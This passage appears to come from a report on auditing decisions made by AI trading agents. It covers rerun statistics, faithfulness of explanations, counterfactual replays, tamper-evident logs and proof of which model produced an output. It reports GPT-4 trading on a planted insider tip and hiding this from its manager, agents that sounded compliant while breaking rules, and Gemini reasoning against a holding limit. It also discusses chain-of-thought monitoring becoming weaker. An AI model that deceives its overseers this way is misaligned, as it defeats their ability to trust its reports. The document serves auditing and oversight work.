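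Two smaller models were much more consistent on a separate task that required the same four lookups every time. Apart from one case with formatting errors, they repeated every decision, lookup and result in all eight runs. A fund could probably make its AI manager easier to replay by requiring a fixed set of lookups before each trade, though the manager would be less free to investigate anything unexpected.

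Agreement between logs is also no evidence that they are complete. When Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from the records of 48 runs, the remaining records still agreed perfectly with one another.

These agents chose among three labels, but an AI manager also has to choose how many shares to trade. If it sold 2,000,000 shares the first time and 1,950,000 in a replay, a strict comparison would count that as a different decision. A reviewer would need to decide in advance how large a difference matters. There is little research to guide that choice. Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of evidence in studies of AI trading agents and found that replays on identical inputs were recorded least often.

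### How many matching reruns are enough?

Suppose a reviewer replays the invented sale 20 times with frozen tool responses, and the manager sells every time. A manager that did something else in 14 percent of runs on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of selling all 20 times, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. So at 95 percent confidence, the reviewer can conclude only that the manager does something else in at most about 14 percent of runs.

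After n matching reruns, the highest rate that the reviewer can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Reruns, all matching | Highest divergence rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three runs are therefore too few to learn much about any one decision, though an average over 50 cases can still describe a model's general behavior. Getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 reruns. At two minutes each, they would take ten hours in sequence, or less if a fund ran many at once. This seems practical for a disputed sale of 2,000,000 shares, but not for every trade. Even at 1 percent, a manager that makes 1,000 decisions a year would be expected to make about ten of them differently on a second try.

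The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent and vary in the same ways as the original could have. Three hundred reruns with one saved seed on an otherwise idle server might all match because the conditions never changed. To estimate how the manager behaves in practice, the reviewer needs different seeds and a server about as busy as it was on the day of the original decision.

Reruns are useful even when their results differ. Suppose the manager sells in 12 of the 20 reruns. The true rate of selling is then probably between 36 and 81 percent, so both selling and holding were normal results for this manager on that information. Nobody would need to look for a malfunction to explain the sale, though the fund might ask why it had let a system trade when the decision was so close. Reviewers can also change one input and see whether the rate moves, but they will need enough reruns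 of both versions to tell a real effect from chance.

### When the original model is gone

Vendors eventually retire their models, and investigations can start years after a trade, so the original model may no longer be available. Rerunning the decision on the vendor's current model would be a poor substitute, even if the two models were equally capable, because they have different weights and may respond differently to the same news. The newer model's training data may also include what happened after the sale. If the stock collapsed, the newer model would be more likely to sell, which would make the original decision look wiser than it was, whereas a rise in the stock would make the decision look reckless.

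Jia tested 15 models for this kind of hindsight, using economic data from 258 months as it stood at the time. Each model made market predictions with and without the date. If adding the date made a model more pessimistic about months in the 2008 financial crisis than about calm months, the model was using what it remembered about the period. All six models from 2026 did this, as did four of the five from 2025, but none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect did.

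Jia also gave the models real data with a false date, more than five years off. The same models' predictions tended to follow the false date, so a date from a crisis could make a model's predictions for a calm month pessimistic. A general memory that the period was bad, even without recall of a particular price, would be enough to distort a replay.

Removing the date from a replay of a real trade usually wouldn't hide it, because the news articles, prices and company names would give it away. Telling the model to forget the outcome doesn't help much either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 economic facts, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. On the questions that were hard to answer without knowing the outcome, GPT-5 was right 76 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent for guessing. It claimed to know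 only 38 percent of the answers.

The researchers then told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event. It claimed that it already knew the outcome 1 percent of the time, down from 39 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction mostly removed the warning that the model knew the answer, so a reviewer who relied on the instruction could mistake a remembered outcome for a good forecast.

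A stand-in model that finished training before the sale would avoid the problem, but vendors' stated cutoff dates aren't exact. Jia found that some models' useful knowledge ended as much as eight months before the stated date, and Qian and colleagues found that a Llama model with a stated cutoff of December 2023 did no better than chance after the middle of 2021. Errors in this direction are fairly harmless here, because the model knows less about later events than its vendor suggests. Even so, the reviewer would learn only what a different model would have done, and can find out how the original would behave only if someone kept it.

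### Replaying everything around the model

Without the original model, a reviewer can still rerun the ordinary software around it, using the model's logged answers. Mao, Ye and colleagues tested this kind of replay in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) with QuantHarness, a system that turns a written request into a trading strategy. AI agents write the strategy's code, ordinary software tests it on past market data, and another AI model, the Judge, recommends whether to accept it.

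The researchers took 44 records of this process and gave each one to an AI auditor in three forms. The first had descriptive file names, links between related files and an index. The second had the same files, numbered instead of named, with no links or index. The third had only the final files. The auditor had to find the evidence needed for a replay.

| Form of the record | Evidence the auditor found | Successful replays |
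|---|---|---|
| Organized | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganized | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The unorganized records contained everything needed, but the auditor never found all of it. The test put these records at a disadvantage, because the auditor could make only 12 lookups for each record and had to find at least 12 items for the audit, plus others for the replay. With the organized records, it could request several items in one lookup. A human investigator with a few weeks to search would surely have replayed some of the unorganized records. But an investigator might have thousands of decisions to check, and an index would save a great deal of time.

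To succeed, a replay had to reproduce the results of the software checks, confirm which version of the code the system had accepted, and show whether the acceptance was properly authorized. It didn't have to produce identical trades or profits, and the researchers used the Judge's saved recommendation without running the Judge again. For the invented sale, a similar replay could confirm that the manager's logged decision led to an authorized order for 2,000,000 shares, but it wouldn't show whether the manager would have made the same decision a second time.

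## Does the model's own explanation show why it traded?

An AI manager's explanation may give the real reason for a trade, but an investigator can't confirm that from the explanation alone. In tests, models have hidden the reason for a trade and have wrongly identified which inputs affected their answers. Rerunning a decision with one input removed gives better evidence, though the result can be hard to interpret when several inputs combine to affect the decision.

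### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. Suppose the AI manager in the invented sale writes that it sold because the stock had grown to 6 percent of the portfolio, above a target of 5 percent. If it would have kept the shares had it not seen a headline about the company's main supplier, the explanation is unfaithful, even if both percentages are right.

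An explanation can also be faithful but inaccurate. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that while the startup was preparing Alpha Arena, its public trading contest between AI models, early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the data in the opposite order despite a note explaining the order. If a model bought because it mistook a falling price for a rising one, the explanation "the price is rising" would give its real reason but be wrong about the market.

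A persuasive explanation may be neither faithful nor accurate. Some financial institutions are experimenting with language models that explain other software's results to their staff, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that these explanations can be plausible without being faithful. Training may add to the problem. Ren and colleagues point out that training a trading model on rewards such as portfolio returns also shapes its written reasoning, so the text isn't a record of how the model reached its decision.

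### The trader that hid an insider tip

In a 2023 experiment that Ren and colleagues summarize, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a trader, put it under pressure and gave it an insider tip. In most runs GPT-4 used the tip, and it usually hid this when it explained the trade to its manager. The researchers also tried instructions not to trade illegally, and the strongest one made such trades very rare but didn't eliminate them.

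The researchers had planted the tip, so they knew what to look for. An investigator who had only the trade and the model's report to its manager might have seen nothing wrong. A log of everything that reached the model would at least have included the tip.

GPT-4 is now several generations old and the trading was simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this. But later work has found the same basic problem. Ren and colleagues describe ReguSim, a simulation that recorded what an agent said separately from the orders it tried to place. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant still placed orders that broke them.

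### Can models tell which inputs mattered?

A model can also explain itself badly without hiding anything. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models with downloadable weights to predict whether a company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a Hong Kong finance worker's license would lapse.

The researchers asked the model whether each input, such as a company's sales divided by its assets, would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on its prediction. They then measured the actual effect with SHAP, a method that changes the inputs in various combinations and averages how far each one moves the prediction.

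| Model | Agreed with SHAP, one-word answer | Agreed with SHAP, answer with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing would give 33 percent. On the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral each got the direction wrong for the input that most affected their predictions. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations depended more on the inputs' names, which included words like "cash" or "profit", than on how the models had used the numbers.

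These results are weaker evidence about an AI manager than they might seem. The researchers asked about each input in general, while a manager's rationale concerns one decision. The models were also small and not very good at the predictions. The question was ambiguous too. A model might call the effect of cash "positive" because cash is good for a company, even though more cash should make bankruptcy less likely. A large current model would probably do better, but the study gives no reason to accept that model's explanation without checking it.

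### What the Alpha Arena models wrote about their trades

In the first season of Alpha Arena, in autumn 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade contracts that track cryptocurrency prices. Every two or three minutes, each model received market data and its account balance. It returned an instruction to buy, sell, hold or close, with a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and an exit plan. Four of the six lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63 percent, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that models in similar contests have made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

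Nof1 published the records of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which bought bitcoin on October 19 with 20x leverage. In its justification, the model cited several market indicators, with figures that match those in the prompt. It also described the price as "well above" a recent average, when the gap was about 0.2 percent. A reviewer can quickly check both claims, but the prompt contained dozens of other figures, and these checks don't show which figures led to the purchase.

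Claude then held the position through 443 consecutive evaluations. The justification field was blank in the last one, just before the sale. A fund that relies on the model's justifications may therefore have no explanation for a decision to hold, although holding a stock through a fall can cost as much as a bad purchase.

The confidence scores were not much help either. Qwen 3 consistently gave the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest, and Nof1 found that the scores seemed unrelated to how well the models traded. But the prompt tied the size of each position to the model's confidence, so the scores probably did affect how much money a model put at risk.

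In one test before the contest, Nof1 didn't let models hold more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about this limit in its internal reasoning. It then announced a new trading plan, gave a neutral explanation in a one-line field meant for its thoughts, and went back to holding. This happened in a trial version, not in live trading, so it can't show how common such behavior is. But a fund that had kept only the one-line field would have lost the internal reasoning, which was more informative.

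### Reasoning written before the decision

Gemini's complaint appeared in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This text is usually better evidence than a rationale written afterward, because it is part of the input from which the model generates its decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective for catching misbehavior than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. Some vendors return only a summary, as *Beyond Training* (2026) documents, so the fund may never receive the full text.

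Researchers have worried for some time that this source of evidence won't last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended using it but called it imperfect and possibly fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning contained, which was encouraging because it suggested that they might also struggle to hide things in it.

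The outlook for monitoring was worse by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined models' ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

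OpenAI's researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can reason without writing may still have written out its real reasons for a particular trade, but an investigator has less basis for assuming so. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants leading AI companies to publish figures on how much their models can do without written reasoning. These figures would help a fund decide how far to rely on the text.

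Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Monitoring improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful. An investigator, though, needs more than the ability to predict the decision. A page about the oversized holding that ends "so I will sell" predicts the sale perfectly, even if the headline prompted the model to look at the holding.

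### Why a fund should keep rationales anyway

Rationales are cheap to keep, and Nof1 found that asking models for a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan improved their trading.

The model's explanations also give a reviewer specific claims to test. If the manager wrote that the holding was 6 percent of the portfolio, the reviewer can check that figure. Exit plans are even more useful, because they commit the model in advance. Claude's plan for the bitcoin trade named a level of one indicator at which Claude would abandon the idea, so anyone could later check whether it had kept to the plan. In Nof1's early tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans more often than the other models did.

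Human managers, too, often explain a decision with reasons that occurred to them later, and they may sincerely believe those reasons. Investigators still question them and compare their answers with emails and trades. Ren and colleagues suggest ranking evidence about AI agents as an auditor would, with the agent's own reasoning at the bottom, like management's statements about its own accounts, which auditors still consider.

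A human manager who explains a trade a year later was present when the decision was made, whereas an AI manager asked the same question is generating new text, possibly with different weights. But if the original model and its inputs were saved, investigators can rerun the AI's decision without a particular headline to see whether it still makes the trade, which they can't do with a person.

### Rerunning the decision with one input removed

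A counterfactual replay tests whether a particular input influenced an AI manager's trade. The reviewer runs the original model many times on the information from the day of the trade, then many more times with that input removed.

Suppose the manager sells in 18 of 20 runs with the supplier headline (90 percent) and in 5 of 20 without it (25 percent). If the headline made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 15,000 such tests. So the headline almost certainly made this version of the manager more likely to sell, given that day's information. The size of the effect is less certain. With only 20 runs of each kind, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 81 percentage points.

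If the manager's rationale mentioned only the size of the holding, it left out an important factor, the headline. The rationale may still have been partly true, since the manager sold five times even without the headline, and the oversized holding could be the reason.

The reviewer can also estimate whether the headline was necessary for the sale that happened. To do this, the reviewer assumes the two rates are accurate and imagines 100 mornings that differ only in the manager's random choices.

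- With the headline, the manager sells on 90 mornings. Without it, the manager would sell on 25, so at most 25 of the 90 sales would have happened anyway. At least 65 of the 90, or 72 percent, needed the headline.
- Without the headline, the manager would hold on 75 mornings. So at most 75 of the 90 sales, or 83 percent, needed it.

There is therefore a 17 to 28 percent chance that the manager would have sold that morning regardless. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they wouldn't show what would have happened that morning.

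Removing a headline also changes the prompt's length and layout, and Nof1 found that models were highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in a prompt. A careful reviewer would repeat the test with an irrelevant headline, such as a sports result. If removing that headline cut the number of sales from 18 to 12, much of the supplier headline's apparent effect might come from editing the prompt.

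Asking the manager whether it would have sold without the headline can't replace running the test. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites research by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues showing that language models can struggle with cause and effect in explanations of this kind. Finding the headline in the input log doesn't show that it caused the sale, either. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a system that fed fake financial news to trading agents. Of the fake items, 69 percent reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7 percent changed the trade.

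### When inputs interact

The 18-to-5 result doesn't show that the headline alone would have caused a sale. Suppose the reviewer also tests the note the manager wrote two weeks earlier: "main supplier in trouble, reduce on strength."

| | Headline included | Headline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Note included | 18 sales in 20 runs | 5 sales in 20 runs |
| Note removed | 6 sales in 20 runs | 4 sales in 20 runs |

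Removing the headline prevents 13 sales, removing the note prevents 12, and removing both prevents only 14. Each had a large effect only because the other was there, so it would make little sense to ask what share of the sales each one caused. Someone who tested only the headline would miss the note's role.

Duplicate inputs cause the opposite mistake. If two news services carried the headline, the manager might still sell 18 times out of 20 when the reviewer removed either copy. Testing the copies one at a time would suggest that the headline didn't matter, even though removing both copies might cut the sales to five.

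The headline's effects may also remain after the reviewer removes it. If the share price fell when the story came out, the price data still reflects the story. If the manager had already copied the story into its notes, deleting the headline from the news feed would not delete the copy. The reviewer would have to decide whether to remove the price fall and the copied story too, and a price history reconstructed without the fall would be partly guesswork.

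Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten inputs can be included or removed in 1,024 combinations, and 20 runs of each would take 20,480 runs. At two minutes a run, that is about 28 days if done in sequence. SHAP saves time by sampling combinations, but AlMarri and colleagues still needed about 440 model calls to explain one loan prediction with around 20 inputs, and each call produced just one number. An AI manager may read hundreds of documents before a trade, so the reviewer has to choose a few inputs to test. The rationale is a reasonable place to find some of them, as long as the reviewer also searches the input log for anything the rationale doesn't mention.

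### Linking each claim to its evidence

Reviewers can also check whether the records support what the manager wrote. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, argues that structured decision logs are necessary for an agent's explanations to reflect what it did. But a long log can be slow to use because someone has to find the few entries that matter to a particular claim.

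*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does some of this work. It runs alongside an AI agent, copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and links them in a graph. Each link has a label, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" or "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final report and follow the links back to the original records.

For the invented sale, the claim that the holding was 6 percent of the portfolio would link to the calculation that produced the figure, which would link to the holdings file. If the file gave 4 percent, the reviewer would see the discrepancy. The claim that the supplier was in trouble would link to the headline or to the manager's note. If a claim had no link, the reviewer would know to ask where it came from.

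Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks, neither involving trading. In one, an agent analyzed air-quality data. The graph linked its reported findings to the tables and charts behind them, and also to an early script that failed and its later repairs. In the other, an agent added a feature to a software library. Its final report mentioned one successful test run, but the graph showed two, each checking different behavior. These are demonstrations, and the researchers didn't measure how often the links were right or whether reviewers worked faster with them.

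Ordinary software copies the records for LEDGER, but an AI model groups them and decides which ones support which claims. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records visible so that a reviewer can check the choices against them. That check matters because automated tools are still poor at identifying the decisive event. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failures in systems with several AI agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time but the decisive step only 14.2 percent.

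Even a perfect graph would show only that the manager had evidence for its claims. The 6 percent figure and the headline could both be genuine and correctly linked when only one of them affected the sale. Evidence links are good for catching false statements, but a counterfactual replay is better for finding out which true statement influenced the decision.

### Looking inside the model

A language model computes a huge number of intermediate values as it processes a prompt. Researchers can look for patterns in these values that correspond to concepts, then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the output changes. According to Ren and colleagues, *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* did this for concepts such as risk aversion. If weakening the pattern for risk aversion made the manager sell in only 6 of 20 runs instead of 18, risk aversion probably contributed to the decision, whatever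 rationale the manager gave.

Inspection might also reveal influences that no one would think to test by removing an input. Another study that Ren and colleagues cite used a model's internal patterns to explain which companies it treats as similar. If the AI manager treated two companies as nearly the same, bad news about one might lead it to sell the other.

The labels on these patterns are researchers' interpretations, and a pattern called "risk aversion" may also respond to other things. A pattern's presence doesn't prove that the model used it. Changing the pattern is a stronger test of whether it did, but a large change may put the model into a state it would never reach in normal trading. In one experiment on manipulated market data, researchers could tell from a model's internal values which runs someone had attacked, but knowing this alone didn't show them which runs had produced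 harmful prices.

This kind of inspection generally requires the model's weights. A fund that runs its own model and has kept the version that traded could hire someone to inspect it, but a fund that rents its model would have to ask the vendor to investigate its own product.

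## How can a reviewer tell that the records are complete and unaltered?

A reviewer can use cryptography to show that nobody has changed a log since a certain time, and can look for missing entries by comparing the log with other firms' records. Both checks take little effort. Proving that a particular model produced a decision is harder, and no method can guarantee that an entry was true when it was recorded.

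These are separate properties, and the records of the invented sale could have some of them without the others.

| Property | How the invented sale's records could lack it |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the record | After the share price recovers, an employee rewrites the manager's rationale |
| Nothing is missing | The fund never logged the manager's first proposal, to sell 3,000,000 shares |
| The entry was true when written | The log contains Tuesday's new prompt, but the manager was still using the old one |
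| The stated model produced the output | An employee wrote the instruction to sell and logged it as the manager's |

### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash is always 32 bytes long. Changing "2,000,000 shares" to "1,500,000 shares" gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

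In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

1. The software hashes the entry "supplier headline received" to get H1.
2. It hashes the entry "sell 2,000,000 shares" together with H1 to get H2.
3. It hashes the entry "order sent to broker" together with H2 to get H3.

If someone later edits the headline entry, H1 changes, and so do H2 and H3. A reviewer who knows the original H3 can recalculate the chain and see that the new H3 doesn't match.

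An intruder who controls the computer could edit an entry and recalculate the hashes. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* addresses this with a secret key that changes with every entry. The logging machine shares its starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine adds a code that nobody can calculate without the current key. It then hashes that key to make the next one and erases the old one.

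Nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who breaks in at noon and finds the noon key can't work out the key for 11:59. The intruder can delete the morning's entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted computer can work out every key from the first one, so it will detect the gap when it next checks the log.

This scheme protects the log from hackers better than from the fund itself. It works only if the machine erases its old keys, and a fund that planned to rewrite its log could keep copies of them.

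### Proving that one entry belongs in the log

To check one entry in a hash chain, a reviewer has to work through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, gives an example with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the four results in two pairs, and then hashes those two results together to get one top hash.

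To prove that record 3 belongs in the log, the fund supplies the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The reviewer then:

1. hashes record 3;
2. hashes the result together with the hash of record 4;
3. hashes that result together with the combined hash of records 1 and 2;
4. compares the answer with the top hash.

The proof for one record in a log of four therefore needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A fund that logs 4,000 records a day will have a million after 250 trading days. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, records, so the proof for any one of them takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The reviewer doesn't have to see the other 999,999 records, which matters to a fund that wants to keep its strategy private.

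Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the tree for logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, their proof for one event takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The logger can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged.

Their design can label each branch of the tree with a fact about the entries below it, such as the largest transaction value. A reviewer could then ask for every order over $10 million and get proof that the fund had provided all such orders in its log. The fund could also delete old entries when a retention period ended and prove that it had deleted nothing else.

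### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

None of this helps if the fund has the only copy of the top hash. The fund could edit an entry, rebuild the tree and present a new log in which everything matches. It therefore has to keep giving the latest hash to someone independent, such as its custodian or a regulator, or publish it, perhaps in a newspaper. The hash reveals practically nothing about the entries, so the fund doesn't have to trust the outsider with its strategy. (Write-once storage at a broker has a similar purpose but depends on the storage system.)

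The more often the fund lodges a hash, the less time it has to alter a record undetected. If the manager decides to sell at 10:15 a.m. and the fund lodges the hash at 5 p.m., the fund has 6 hours and 45 minutes to rewrite the record of that decision. Lodging a hash every minute would cut that to a minute at most, and the hashes would total only about 12 kilobytes over a US trading day.

The fund could also keep two versions of the log and give the auditor a hash from one and the regulator a hash from the other. To catch this, the auditor and regulator have to compare their hashes, or the fund has to publish each hash where everyone can see it. Someone also has to check the log against the hashes. As Crosby and Wallach point out, if the fund knows nobody will check a particular hash, it can alter the entries that hash covers without being caught.

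### Finding what the log leaves out

A reviewer can use a Merkle tree to prove that recorded entries are unchanged, but not to find entries that the fund never made. To find those, the reviewer needs a list compiled by someone other than the fund.

For trades, such lists already exist. Ren and colleagues give the example of an agent whose own book shows 3,000 shares of a stock while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The difference is a reason for the firm to look for a missing or mistaken entry, though it doesn't prove which record is wrong. In the invented sale, the broker's confirmations and the custodian's deliveries should both total 2,000,000 shares, and the reviewer can check the broker's executions against the exchange's records.

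The reviewer should start with the outsiders' lists and look for each item in the fund's log. Starting with the log would mostly confirm the entries already in it. The set of outsiders also has to be complete, as JPMorgan's unmonitored venues showed. Comparing end-of-day holdings isn't enough, because they would still match if the log omitted both a morning purchase of 5,000 shares and the sale of those shares that afternoon.

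Other firms have no record of the manager's notes, its rejected proposals or its decisions to hold. The model vendor's bill might show that some of these are missing from the fund's records. If the vendor charged for 1,240 requests and the fund logged 1,200, the missing 40 could include answers that the fund threw away.

Ren and colleagues found no study that had tested reconciliation on an AI agent's book by deliberately introducing errors, so there is no good estimate of how many errors it would catch.

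### Receipts signed by the receiver

An AI manager also sends requests to news services, data providers and other tools, and these leave less formal records than trades do. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whoever receives an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. In Figuera's system, called Sello, a news search would work like this:

1. The manager asks the news service for stories about the supplier.
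2. The service answers and writes a receipt containing the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the reply.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs it.
4. The service publishes the receipt in a public log, built as a Merkle tree, whose top hash independent witnesses also sign.

The fund can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key. This is the main advantage over the receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which the agent's own software signs. Those receipts can show that a model invented a search or left one out of its report, but a fund that controls the software could forge them.

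Services have little reason to issue Sello receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The computing time is too short to be the obstacle, since creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28.

Even with wide adoption, a set of receipts could be incomplete. The public log's operator could return ten receipts when there were twenty, and all ten would pass every check. If the manager used a service that didn't issue receipts, a reviewer would find none for that service.

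Sello also lets an owner check on its agent, but an investigator may need to check on the owner. As the owner, the fund would hold the only key to the receipts and could choose which ones to show. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt for a regulator, but hasn't built this. The fund would still have to keep the original stories, because the receipts contain only their hashes.

A receipt can also show whether the receiver accepted a request, which the sender's log can't. A broker may have refused an order that the fund logged as sent. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) reports tests in which the checking software rejected all 700 acceptance receipts that had valid signatures but didn't match the message, the receiver or the rules in force.

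### Checking the model by recomputing its answer

A vendor can run a compressed copy of a model to save money, and its software may have faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that served the Kimi K2 model. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version on rough measures of how the model used tools.

*DiFR* describes a way to check whether a logged answer came from the approved model, despite small rounding differences between computers. The reviewer feeds the logged answer back into the approved model, using the random seed from the original run. At each step the model should produce the same token, except where rounding changes the result of a near tie. When the tokens differ, the method measures how much higher the approved model scored its own token than the logged one. A small gap is probably due to rounding,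 while a large one suggests a different model or setting.

More than 98 percent of tokens matched when the vendor had followed the specification. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a copy compressed to four-bit numbers from the specified model. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one of the three models, the method could reliably detect a small increase in temperature when the reviewer used the same chips and software as the vendor, but not when the reviewer allowed for several kinds of chip.

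If the AI manager writes 100 tokens per decision, a reviewer would need to pool the text from several decisions to identify a compressed copy of the model. Pooling wouldn't help if the vendor had switched models for only one decision, though an entirely different model would probably take less text to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints, condensed records of a model's internal values that the vendor saves during the run. The fingerprints revealed four-bit compression after only two tokens. But they can't show how the text was chosen, which is a serious weakness when a trade is disputed. An employee could write "sell 2,000,000 shares", run those words through the approved model and get valid fingerprints.

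Someone who knows the reviewer's tolerance might also design a substitution to stay within it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that recomputes internal values. In a common 16-bit number format, the rounding errors were too large for the check to give a meaningful guarantee. So recomputation is good at catching ordinary shortcuts and faults, but less reliable against a determined cheat. The reviewer also needs the model's weights. A fund that runs its own model can supply them, but a vendor will probably refuse to share them.

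### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

With secure hardware, the reviewer doesn't need the model's weights but has to trust the chip maker. The chips isolate a program from the computer's operator and produce an attestation, which is a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If that software includes the approved model and signs each answer, a reviewer can link the answer to the model. The attestation doesn't cover the fund's prompt, which arrives with each request, so the fund would have to make sure the signature on each answer covered the prompt too.

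Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown from confidential computing of about 1 to 3 percent on well-configured machines. Standard software without the right adjustments ran 30 to 40 percent slower. They didn't test whether the security works. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the secure mode on Nvidia's earlier H100 chips left the chip's main memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. The next generation of chips encrypts both.

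A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It's a mathematical proof that a computation followed stated rules, and it can hide the model's weights from the person checking it. The proof is quick to check but slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, in arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for.

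| System | What it proves | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One run of Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkAgent | A coding assistant's complete run | 100 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Random parts of a response from Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | About 0.01 seconds |
| Attestable | Text from Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 seconds per token | Not given |

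The zkLLM times come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the coding-assistant result comes from *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). The systems prove different things on different hardware, so the table isn't a ranking, but proving has clearly become faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model one token at a time with zkLLM would take about 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. At the speed Xia and colleagues list for Attestable, proving a 2,000-token answer from a larger model would take about 38 seconds.

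Some of the savings come from proving less. *Sable* (2026) reports proving overhead per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, but its proofs don't hide the weights, and its tests ran on a faster chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random parts of the computation as the vendor ran it, whereas most earlier systems prove a simplified version with different arithmetic. Its tests produced no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of individual calculations. At the default setting, however, a vendor could skip almost half of the computation included in the overhead estimate and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would make the overhead about 6.6 times as large.

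*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that gives up most of the cryptographic guarantee. The vendor puts the model's internal values in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the reviewer checks a small selection of those values. The method assumes that different models produce values distinct enough to tell apart.

Recomputation is probably the best choice for a fund that runs its own model, since the fund can give the reviewer the weights. Secure hardware is probably the most practical option for a fund that rents a model. Such a fund could ask for zero-knowledge proofs only for its largest trades, but it would have to arrange this beforehand so that the vendor saved the necessary data.

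### Fixing the random choices in advance

Even if the approved model produced the logged answer, someone may have picked that answer from several runs. Suppose the AI manager would sell in 25 percent of runs, and an employee wants it to sell. The employee can rerun it until it sells and log only that run. The chance of at least one sale in ten runs is about 94 percent (1 − 0.75^10). The logged run would be genuine, and the log could still be provably unaltered.

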